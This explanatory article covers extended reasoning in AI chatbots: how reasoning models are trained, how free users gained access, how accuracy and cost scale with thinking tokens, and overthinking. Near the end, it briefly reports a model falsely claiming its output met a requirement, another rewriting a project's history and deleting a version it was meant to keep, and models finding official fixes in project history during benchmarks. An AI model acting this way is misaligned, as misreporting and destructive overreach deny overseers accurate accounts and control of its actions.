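# Extended reasoning for every chatbot user: cost, safety and reliability

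## What extended reasoning is and how free users got it

Extended reasoning is a setting in AI chat products that makes the language model work through a question at greater length, in writing, before it answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT calls it Think or Thinking, and Google's Gemini calls it Extended. The setting uses reasoning models, which are language models trained to write intermediate reasoning before answering. OpenAI released its first reasoning model to paying subscribers in September 2024. By August 2026, free users of ChatGPT and Gemini could turn on some form of extended reasoning. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, including both paying and free users.

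### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in units called tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The network uses the user's question and the reply so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has a hundred thousand entries or more. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A token with score z gets the probability exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred runs.

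Each round takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, whatever the question. A model that has to begin its reply with the result of a long calculation does about as much computing for the first digit as for the word "Paris" after "The capital of France is". To do more computing on a question, the model has to write more tokens. The extra tokens also serve as memory, because later rounds can read a subtotal already in the text instead of calculating it again. The text written before the answer is called the chain of thought, and its tokens are called thinking tokens.

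Suppose a user asks how long a night train is moving if it leaves at 22:47, arrives at 06:12 and stands still for 35 minutes on the way. A model that replies at once has to commit to a number of hours in its first few tokens. The gap between the two times is a little over seven hours, so "7" is a tempting start, and after that the rest of the sentence has to fit the 7. With thinking switched on, the model first writes that 22:47 to midnight is 1 hour 13 minutes, that midnight to 06:12 is another 6 hours 12 minutes, that the two make 7 hours 25 minutes, and that taking off the stop leaves 6 hours 50 minutes. Then it gives the answer, 6 hours 50 minutes. The user gets one short sentence either way, with a longer wait in the second case. (This is a made-up example, and a strong current model may well get it right without thinking. The same thing happens with harder problems.)

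A model without extended reasoning draws its answer y from p(y | x), where x is the question. A reasoning model first draws a chain of thought z from p(z | x), then draws the answer from p(y | x, z). The second step does not guarantee that z is sound, so a mistake in z, such as a wrong subtotal, can affect the answer.

OpenAI's online Academy describes reasoning as working through problems logically "rather than just giving the most likely answer". This contrast is loose, because a reasoning model still picks every token by probability, including those in its final answer. The difference is that the probabilities for the final answer also depend on the reasoning the model has already written. When GPT-5 was current, the Academy recommended reasoning models for debugging code, multi-step mathematics and analysing a case study, but suggested starting with a non-reasoning model for drafting,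 summarising and most other office work.

### How training made the chain longer

Models wrote chains of thought before anyone trained them specifically to do so. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that if a prompt contained a few worked examples, a large model would write out its steps and solve more word problems. But the user had to supply the examples, and the model had not been trained to find steps that lead to right answers.

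Models practiced reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and receives a score for each, instead of imitating text as in ordinary training. OpenAI disclosed little about how it did this for o1, its first reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, and the core of its method is simple enough to follow by hand.

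The training software has the model attempt a problem with a known answer several times, say sixteen. A small program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The software then subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an adjusted score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Finally, the software adjusts the network to make the tokens in the positive attempts more probable and those in the negative attempts less probable. Over many thousands of problems, habits that accompany right answers grow stronger. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because every attempt then scores the same as the average.

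During training, the model's average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. The model also began to recheck its work and try a second approach when the first stalled. Training probably reinforced these habits because attempts that included them were correct more often. The version trained only in this way produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the model it released to the public, DeepSeek therefore started with thousands of readable examples and added further rounds of training.

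The method needs a way to check answers. A math answer can be compared with the known solution and code can be run against tests, but there is no comparable check for advice on how to handle a landlord or whether to worry about a rash. Most chatbot messages are closer to these questions than to math problems, so nobody can assume that a habit learned on checkable problems helps as much with them. The check also covers only the final answer, so a chain of reasoning with a false step gets full marks if its result happens to be right.

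### Paid once, and paid at every answer

All of this training takes place before release, and the developer pays for the computing once per model, however many people later use it. Inference compute is the computing used each time the model answers, and every answer that uses extended reasoning needs more of it.

A common rule of thumb is that training a network of N parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and writing one token afterwards takes about 2 × N. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and a 300-token reply takes about 6 × 10¹³. Adding 3,000 thinking tokens before the same reply makes it take eleven times as much computation. The total computation used for replies exceeds that used for training after roughly 100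 billion short replies, or about 9 billion replies with thinking tokens.

The estimate leaves out the cost of reading the question and of the reinforcement learning, but it shows which terms a developer can control when it wants to offer reasoning for free. The developer can cap the number of thinking tokens or use a smaller N. OpenAI has used a smaller N for its free users.

### From a paid preview to a free button

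On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, along with a smaller model, o1-mini. ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers got both, with an initial limit of thirty messages a week on the larger model. Free users got neither, but OpenAI said it planned to give them o1-mini.

DeepSeek offered free users a reasoning model before OpenAI did. On January 20, 2025, it released R1 for anyone to download and made it free to use on its own website and app through a button labelled DeepThink. On January 31, OpenAI released o3-mini, the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users, who could reach it by selecting "Reason" below the message box. R1 may have affected the timing, but OpenAI had said the previous September that it intended to give free users a reasoning model, so the order of events does not show that R1 caused the decision.

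Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, introduced an extended thinking mode with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. Free users could use the model, but the mode was limited to paying users. Anthropic has replaced that model several times since, so Claude's plans may include different features today.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, bringing reasoning to people who had never sought it out. A router, software that chooses which model or effort level will answer each message, could now send a free user's harder question to a reasoning model without the user selecting anything.

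Google then let free users choose between two thinking levels in Gemini, Standard and Extended. It began introducing them around its 2026 I/O conference, and PhoneArena's *Gemini’s new thinking modes are now free for everyone* (2026) dates their general release to June. Free and paying users can pick either level on the same two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and a lighter version of it, according to Android Authority's *Google brings Gemini's 'Extended' thinking to everyone, no subscription needed*. A deeper level, Deep Think, runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro and is available only to AI Ultra subscribers, who pay $100 to $200 a month according to PhoneArena. Android Authority also warned that Extended would probably use up people's allowances faster, and that better answers were likely but not guaranteed.

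ChatGPT followed on August 6, 2026, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would become the default model that week for Free users and for those on Go, a low-priced subscription. It planned to add unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions a week later. The unlimited chats were in place by August 12, when Bonifacic (2026) listed them in *ChatGPT*, an Engadget guide to what the product offers for free. OpenAI promised no limit on everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, but kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools.

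The Think button for free users runs on Luna, which OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes as the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Plus and Pro subscribers received a slider that sets how much thought goes into each response, and it runs on the flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder, an AI news site, summed up the August change for free users as more chats but a weaker model. That is fair if Luna is compared with Sol, but less fair if it is compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users had the week before, as Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT’s latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026) reported. In OpenAI's own tests, Luna made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant.

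The models have changed twice since. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT began moving to GPT-6 on October 7. Paying users were to get GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go users were to get GPT-6 Luna from the following day. Loupia (2026), in *GPT‑6 pour tous*, reported on October 8 that free users were starting to receive a lighter version of GPT-6 than subscribers. But at the end of October, OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for Free and Go users, both by default and under Think. The release notes are probably more reliable, because the help page describes Luna as "becoming" the default, which was true in August, and OpenAI may not have updated that passage. It remains unclear whether Think also moved to GPT-6 Luna.

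GPT-6 also does not entirely fit the definition of a reasoning model as one that finishes reasoning before it answers. It can start its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings as they come.

On November 17, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A version of Sol tuned for conversation reached ChatGPT about a week later. Schock (2026), in *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT*, reported that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got it, with the usual thinking levels for each plan, but that Free and Go users did not and were given no date. Schock's article is weak evidence for these details because it is a German news item written with AI tools and based largely on a report by heise online. Its account does fit the pattern of August and October, when subscribers also got the larger model.

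Two people who both "have extended reasoning" may therefore have different things. In Gemini, free users and ordinary subscribers choose between the same two levels on the same Flash models. In ChatGPT, they use different models, and OpenAI does not place Think on the scale from Medium to Extra High that subscribers see. Go subscribers pay but get the same Luna model and Think button as free users. OpenAI also uses "Pro" for both a subscription and the highest thinking level, and Business and Enterprise customers can have the level without the subscription.

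| Product and plan | Thinking levels a user can select | Model behind them | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Default chat, or Think | GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's pages conflict) | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | Instant, Medium, High | Chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol | Levels October 2026, model November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro, Business and Enterprise | Instant, Medium, High, Extra High, Pro | Chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol; GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level in October | Levels October 2026, model November 2026 |
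| Gemini, free and paid | Standard, Extended | Gemini 3.5 Flash and its lighter version | June 2026 |
| Gemini AI Ultra | The same, plus Deep Think | Gemini 3.1 Pro for Deep Think | June 2026 |

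## How accuracy changes as a model thinks longer

In most tests, a model gets more answers right when it thinks longer. Each increase in thinking time tends to help less than the one before, and on some questions thinking longer makes the answer worse. The benefit to a user depends on the question and on how the software uses the extra computing.

### Three ways to spend inference compute

Test-time scaling means having a trained model use more computation to produce its answers. The model can write one longer chain of thought, make several separate attempts, or search through partial solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these three procedures because they fail in different ways.

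A single longer chain is the simplest to run. Reasoning models extend their chains on their own, and software can make them continue by blocking the token that would end the reasoning. But all the extra computation goes into one attempt, so a model that misreads the question early on can recover only by correcting the mistake later in the same chain.

With separate attempts, the model answers the same question several times from scratch. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

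pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 30% of the time gets at least one right answer in five independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. But a chatbot user wants one answer, so the software has to choose among the five. If the answer is code, the software can run each version against a set of tests and return one that passes. When no such check exists, it can return the most common answer.

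Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a question with two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability p. The majority vote is right if at least three attempts are right, which happens with probability 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. This is 0.68 for p = 0.6, which is better than a single attempt, but 0.32 for p = 0.4, which is worse. Voting makes the model's more common answer win more often, whether or not it is correct. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers tend to scatter. If three wrong attempts give three different numbers, two right ones are enough to win.

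The pass@k formula holds for one question at a time, and applying it to a model's average score overestimates the benefit of repeated attempts. Hariri and colleagues had 20 model configurations answer 120 competition mathematics problems 80 times each. The median configuration was right on 56% of single attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced a right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But the median configuration solved only 82% of the problems even once in 80 attempts, because some were far beyond it. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, also failed some questions every time. At high effort, it got 341 questions right in all 80 attempts and 650 wrong in all 80.

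Choosing a right answer from the attempts was harder than producing one. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had the highest single-attempt score in the mathematics test, 75.6%. When it made 80 attempts at each problem, at least one was right for 91.7% of the problems, but a vote among the attempts picked the right answer for only 78.3%. Eighty times the computing therefore raised the score by less than three points. When Hariri and colleagues instead picked the attempt whose tokens had the highest average log probability, a rough measure of the model's confidence, the score fell to 65.8%.

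The smaller gpt-oss model attempted 186 newer competition problems 80 times each at low, medium and high effort. A second model graded each attempt without seeing the correct answer. Choosing the best-graded attempt for each problem gave scores of 58%, 76% and 82% at the three effort levels. At least one of the 80 attempts was right on 73%, 92% and 94% of the problems. Longer chains of reasoning therefore solved problems that 80 short ones had missed. However, about 16% of the high-effort attempts reached the limit of 81,920 tokens before finishing, compared with none of the low-effort attempts.

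The third procedure, search, chooses among partial solutions before any attempt is complete. The software has the model write several possible next steps, scores them, drops the weak ones and continues from the rest. In a sudoku, a program can safely drop a half-filled grid as soon as a row contains the same digit twice, because filling the remaining squares can't fix the error. Most questions have no test like that, so a second model has to estimate how promising each partial solution is. If a bad estimate removes every path to the right answer, further computing on the remaining paths can't recover it.

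OpenAI describes the free Think button as giving Luna "more time to work through the answer". That description fits a single longer chain, but it could also fit the other two procedures. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning is not itself the source of improvement, and that extra computing helps most when it explores different relevant approaches and there is a reliable way to judge between them.

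### Why the gains look like a straight line on a logarithmic axis

Charts of accuracy against computing usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each mark stands for ten times as much as the last. On such a chart the gains often form a nearly straight line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule as

accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

and credits it to a 2024 study by Charlie Snell and colleagues. Under this rule every doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens helps as much as going from 16,000 to 32,000, though the second step takes sixteen times as many extra tokens.

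One likely reason is that questions vary widely in how much thinking they need. Suppose a test has 90 questions, of which thirty need between 100 and 1,000 thinking tokens, thirty need between 1,000 and 10,000, and thirty need between 10,000 and 100,000. A model limited to 1,000 tokens per question solves the first thirty. It needs 9,000 more tokens per question to solve the next thirty, and another 90,000 to solve the last thirty. More generally, if the questions' requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from t₀ to t₁, a budget of B tokens per question solves a share log(B/t₀) / log(t₁/t₀) of them, so the share solved rises in a straight line with log B.

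Accuracy follows a curve of the same shape when a model makes repeated attempts. A question that the model gets right with probability p takes about 1/p attempts to solve. If a test contains similar numbers of questions with p near 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, the model solves roughly one more group with each tenfold increase in attempts.

The straight line depends as much on the mix of questions as on the model, so it may not continue. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, and on a test full of easy questions it stops rising after the first few hundred tokens. If every question is too hard for the model, the line is flat from the start. The *Guide* adds that each task has a thinking budget beyond which returns diminish sharply.

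### What each effort level adds on GPT-5.6 Luna

The most useful measurements for free ChatGPT users come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It ran GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind the Think button when OpenAI announced the button, at six effort levels. Its Intelligence Index combines ten evaluations into one score, which is not a percentage of right answers because some of the evaluations use other scales. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5*, except for the cost per added point, which is calculated from the two columns before it.

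| Effort level | Index | Cost of the whole test run | Cost per added point | Thinking tokens per task | Wait before the answer starts | Generation time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 16 | $23 | – | 0 | 0.8 s | 13 s |
| Low | 21 | $27 | about $1 | 559 | 1.8 s | 17 s |
| Medium | 25 | $44 | about $4 | 2,000 | 2.3 s | 32 s |
| High | 32 | $108 | about $9 | 7,000 | 9.7 s | 97 s |
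| Extra high | 35 | $179 | about $24 | 15,000 | 35 s | 147 s |
| Max | 37 | $320 | about $70 | 28,000 | 123 s | 257 s |

Going from no reasoning to low effort adds five points for $4, while going from extra high to max adds two points for $141. Artificial Analysis rounds the index to whole numbers, so the true gain at the last step could be between one and three points, and each point could cost between $47 and $141. Even $47 is far more than a point costs at the first step.

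Measured against thinking tokens, the results come fairly close to the logarithmic rule. From low effort upward, each doubling of thinking tokens adds two to four points of accuracy. The gain per thousand tokens falls from almost three points between low and medium effort to about 0.15 points between extra high and max.

The waiting times vary more between measurements than the costs do. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, which uses a slightly earlier version of the index, lists the same $320 and 28,000 reasoning tokens for Luna at max effort, but a wait of 178 seconds before the answer starts and 375 seconds of generation per task. Luna produced 110 tokens a second in that measurement, compared with 159 in the one used for the table above. The wait includes the thinking, and the generation time excludes network delays and other overhead.

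These tasks are much more demanding than ordinary chat. They include operating a computer through a terminal, research-level physics problems and questions about long professional documents. Even without reasoning, Luna writes about 2,000 tokens per task. Someone who asks for a recipe or a train time would wait less and use far fewer tokens at every reasoning level. The table is better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for what one message costs.

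It also doesn't show what a free user gets from Think, because OpenAI promised "higher reasoning" without naming an effort level. If Think corresponds to medium, the answer starts after a couple of seconds and Luna performs far below its best. If it corresponds to max, the user may wait two minutes. OpenAI may also have tuned the chat version differently from the one it sells to developers, and may since have moved Think to GPT-6 Luna.

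On shorter exam questions, much more of the gain comes at low effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models, including Luna, at several effort levels. They skipped max effort for Luna and the other proprietary models because it was too expensive. On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, Luna got 25% right with no reasoning, 76% at low effort, 85% at medium, 95% at high and 97% at extra high. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the figures were 64%, 82%, 85%, 89% and 90%. Low effort alone produced about 70% of the total improvement on both tests. Going from high to extra high added only one or two points, well within the margin of error.

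For office work and coding, some of the gain from higher effort may come from finding answers rather than working them out. Sun and colleagues also gave the models 44 software repair tasks in which the project's saved history could contain the official fix. Luna solved 39% at low effort and 84% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 48% at low effort and 57% at extra high, so the gain fell from 45 points to nine. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol had opened the official fix in 16% of the tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. Users would often want a model to look up a known solution, but a benchmark that allows this will overstate how much the extra reasoning improves problem solving.

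A user or developer can also get better answers by choosing a larger model instead of a higher effort level. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three sizes, and Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) reports that for every effort level of Terra, the middle size, some level of Luna or Sol scored higher at no extra cost, or as high for less. More thinking on the small model was sometimes a better use of money than less thinking on a bigger one. Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 32 at high effort, but the full run cost $108 with Luna and $2,086 with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also showed diminishing returns, with an added point costing about $140 between low and medium effort and about $940 between extra high and max.

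### Longer problems need longer chains

An average over a whole test doesn't show how the need for thinking grows with the size of a problem. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, using tasks whose size they could set exactly. The models had to add up n numbers, find the item at a given position in a list of n, decide whether a string of n brackets was properly nested, or decide whether a string of n binary digits contained an even number of ones. The sizes ran from 2 to 500, with 100 examples of each. The five models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had trained them on the output of R1, a larger model. Each model could think as long as it chose, up to 75,000 tokens, so the study shows how much thinking a problem leads a model to do, but not what happens when someone raises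 the effort level.

The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as the problem grew:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × exp(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate on a problem of size zero, p∞ is the floor that the rate approaches on very large problems, and ν is the size over which most of the decline happens. For addition, ν was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. A constant risk, at each number, of an error that makes the answer wrong would produce this curve. Under this simplified assumption, the risk was nearly 4% per number for the smallest model and just under 0.3% for the largest.

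Bigger models could therefore handle longer sums, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by about 1.6. The models also wrote more as the problems grew, but on the list task, doubling the length of the list made correct answers only about 1.45 times as long. Laber and colleagues found no strong evidence that bigger models needed fewer tokens for a correct answer. If this holds for today's commercial models, a larger model will solve more problems but won't use fewer tokens for each correct answer. The exact exponents may not carry over, because the models in the study are more than a year old, come from one family and were built on different base models.

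Reasoning models also lengthen their chains of thought without anyone setting an effort level. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models 3,000 logic puzzles in which they had to identify which two of up to sixteen variables determined an outcome. The models' responses grew longer in proportion to the number of variables and the number of observations they had to check. DeepSeek-R1 stayed nearly perfect throughout. DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, lost accuracy on the harder logical functions when it could write out its steps. When it had to answer directly, its accuracy fell to chance or close to zero almost at once.

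With more reasoning effort, a model can handle larger problems before it becomes unreliable. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with problems built on the relations "front" and "behind", each posed in two logically equivalent forms. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on problems up to size 1,024, where low effort was already unreliable. At size 2,048, in a test that also changed how the problems were presented, the model at high effort solved 94% of the original versions but only 65% of the equivalent ones. It had not used up its token budget, so a larger one would not have fixed these errors.

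### When more thinking lowers accuracy

Overthinking can mean either that a model wastes tokens by reasoning after it has the right answer, or that the extra reasoning leads it to abandon that answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a 2025 paper by Aryo Gema and colleagues, documented tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeats part of that work. For each question, the model wrote five answers, and the researchers sorted these by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Accuracy dropped as the reasoning got longer on a test of social bias and a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, but rose on questions that combine facts from several texts and on simulated customer service in a shop. When the researchers added distractors, which are passages that look relevant but do not help, longer reasoning was associated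 with lower accuracy on every benchmark and for every model they tried. This is a concern for chatbots, which often answer from search results or uploaded files that contain plenty of irrelevant material.

To see how a distractor might do this, suppose a user asks whether a parcel posted on Tuesday will arrive by Friday if delivery takes two days, and mentions that the courier lost 3% of its parcels last year. A short chain gets to Thursday and says yes. A longer one may start to estimate the chance of a loss, bring in public holidays and end with an answer to a different question. (This is a made-up example.)

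Sorting answers by length cannot show that length caused the errors, because a model that starts badly will often write more. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) repeats an explanation from earlier work that short answers come from reasoning chains that were on the right path from the start, while long ones come from chains with an early flaw that the model then tries to repair. It also describes cases where the model reaches the correct answer, expresses doubt about it and then follows a longer, wrong path.

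On *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models improved on all but two datasets when their reasoning effort was raised from medium to high. Both models also wrote more tokens on the questions they got wrong. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning and more errors, so a model can write the most on questions it gets wrong and still benefit from reasoning longer.

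A cleaner method is to take one chain of reasoning and cut it off at different points. Guan, Li and colleagues did this in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), using six open models on mathematics, science and coding questions. They collected 16 chains per question, cut each about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and answers from the complete chain were nine percentage points less accurate than those from the peak.

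The two kinds of overthinking, generating tokens after accuracy has peaked and losing accuracy, did not increase together. On MATH500, a set of comparatively easy mathematics problems, 79% of the tokens came after the peak, but accuracy fell by less than two points. On GPQA, 61% of the tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Late in the reasoning chains, most steps did not change accuracy, but those that did were increasingly likely to lower it.

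The nine-point loss is probably an overestimate, because Guan and colleagues picked the peak after seeing the results. A chain of average length was cut in about thirty places, with only 16 answers at each. If the true accuracy were 50% at all thirty, the best of them would still score about 75% by luck, and the chain would appear to lose 25 points by continuing. This problem is smaller where the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so the share of wasted tokens on easy mathematics is more trustworthy than the loss of accuracy on GPQA. A product also cannot stop every chain at its peak, because finding the peak requires the right answer, which is not available while the model is thinking. Even for the same model and question, the share of tokens after the peak differed between chains by an average of 20 percentage points.

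Accuracy can rise and then fall as a chain of reasoning grows, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model splits a problem into m steps, and one wrong step ruins the answer. Smaller steps are easier, so suppose the risk of error from each step's difficulty is 9/m². Each step also carries a 1% risk of an unrelated slip, such as miscopying a number. The chance of a right answer is then (1 − 9/m² − 0.01)^m, which is 35% for ten steps, 55% for thirty and 33% for a hundred. Adding steps helps at first because each one becomes easier, but eventually the added risk of slips outweighs that benefit. For a more capable model, with a difficulty risk of 2.25/m², the best number of steps falls from thirty to fifteen, and the chance of success at that best number rises from 55% to 74%.

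Real chains tolerate more errors than this, since a model can go back and correct a step. Still, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarizes measurements by Wu and colleagues that match the pattern. Accuracy rises and then falls as chains lengthen, and it peaks at a shorter length for more capable models. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that accumulate at a rate set by how hard each step is. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the errors to the limited capacity of the model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text.

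There is only weak evidence that a higher effort setting lowers average accuracy on current commercial models. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, average scores usually rose with effort, and the exceptions were mostly small. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in which a model works through a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high. At extra high, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed. If the two levels were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 dropped further on the same test, from 81% at high effort to 73% at max, but the margins of error overlap. Each model attempted each of these tasks once per level. In a separate check with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them.

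For a single user, though, a chance reversal is as annoying as a systematic one. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a problem at either of two effort levels, then 9% of the time it succeeds at the lower level and fails at the higher one. So a user who turns up the effort on a question the model has already answered correctly can get a wrong answer the second time.

The waste of tokens is much better established. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, its most expensive level cost up to 42 times as much as its lowest. Sun and colleagues compare effort to a fixed multiplier on computing, because the models did not return to the shorter route when a task turned out to be easy. Turning reasoning off sometimes raised the cost too. On one set of multi-step tasks, Luna needed about 21 model calls without reasoning and about five at low effort, so the runs without reasoning cost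 more than four times as much.

Much of the extra work at high effort is checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning levels, it made about seven checks per task at the lowest level and twelve at the highest. Checking helps only if the model checks the right thing. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest tested effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the official test for it. The low-effort run had passed. In another task, the open model GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive material from a software project. At maximum effort, it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a version it was supposed to keep. The lower-effort run left the history alone and passed.

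Some failures have little to do with the amount of reasoning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual tasks, including counting objects in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved two without reasoning and nine at extra high effort, at nearly a hundred times the cost per task. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. The models failed to pick out the right details in the image, so a longer chain of thought still started from the wrong information.

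## What longer thinking costs per answer and across a billion users

At OpenAI's list price, 5,000 thinking tokens from GPT-5.6 Luna cost about 0.6 cents. That much thinking for a hundred million answers a day would cost $600,000 daily. OpenAI's own cost is probably different, and it depends heavily on how many users' answers a chip can write at once, which falls as chains of thought get longer.

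### Why a thinking token costs money

A chip that runs a language model keeps the model's parameters in memory and reads them again at each step of generating text. Reading them usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip can read 8,000 gigabytes and perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reading the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds, while the 2 × 10¹¹ operations for one token take 0.05 milliseconds. A chip serving a single user would therefore spend more than 99% of its time waiting for data from memory.

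Providers avoid this waste through batching, in which the chip reads the parameters once and writes one token for each of many users. In the example, about 250 users could share each read before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. When one answer ends, the software puts another user's request in its place. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured 46 AI models on two generations of Nvidia chips and found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. However, larger batches also make each user wait longer for each token.

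Long answers limit how large a batch can be. For every token in the text, the model's attention mechanism computes a key, used to calculate how relevant that token is to the next one, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The chip stores both in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and the model normally reads all of it to write the next one.

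*From Tokens to Watt-hours* gives the total number of these reads. For a question of T_in tokens and an output of T_out tokens, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) counts

T_out × T_in + T_out × (T_out − 1) / 2

reads of a stored token. With a 100-token question and a 300-token reply, that comes to about 75,000. Adding 5,000 thinking tokens makes the output about 18 times as long but raises the reads to 14.6 million, or 195 times as many. The arithmetic in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the length, so the cache matters little in short answers and much more in long ones.

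The cache also takes up memory. Suppose the chip in the example has 180 gigabytes of memory, and each token's keys and values take a tenth of a megabyte. The parameters leave 80 gigabytes free, which is enough for 800,000 tokens. The chip can therefore hold the caches of 800 users with 1,000 tokens each, but only 80 users with 10,000 tokens each.

Chung and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran Qwen3 32B, an open model that can work with or without reasoning, on one Nvidia B200 chip. In ordinary conversation, the chip could handle 512 requests at once and used 0.151 joules per token. On reasoning problems, it could handle only 128 and used 0.312 joules per token. The answers were also eleven times as long, so each took 23 times as much energy. About half of the rise in energy per token remained when both tasks ran in batches of 128, because the chip still had to read more cache for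 the longer texts.

Tokens late in a chain of reasoning use the most energy. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) tested four reasoning models, letting them write up to 128,000 tokens. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 from the first 8,000 tokens to the last. The hardware could write roughly two thirds to four fifths fewer answers at once, but still drew 78% to 94% of its initial power.

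*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) seems to contradict this. With thinking switched on, its test model wrote 75% more tokens per problem on AIME, the mathematics competition, but the energy per token changed by less than 0.4%. The test probably used little or no batching, since the whole system used almost 30 joules per token. That would explain the result, because a long answer can't crowd out other users when the system is serving only one. For a busy chatbot, the batched measurements are the better guide.

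### How providers lower the cost

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass through the large model. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them together, which it can do because the guesses are already written down. It accepts them up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If the draft model guesses k tokens and each has an independent chance a of being accepted, the average number of tokens per pass is

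1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ

With four guesses, each with an 80% chance of being accepted, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. It wastes some computation on rejected guesses, but the chip has spare computing capacity while it waits for data from memory. The gain shrinks when a large batch already uses that capacity.

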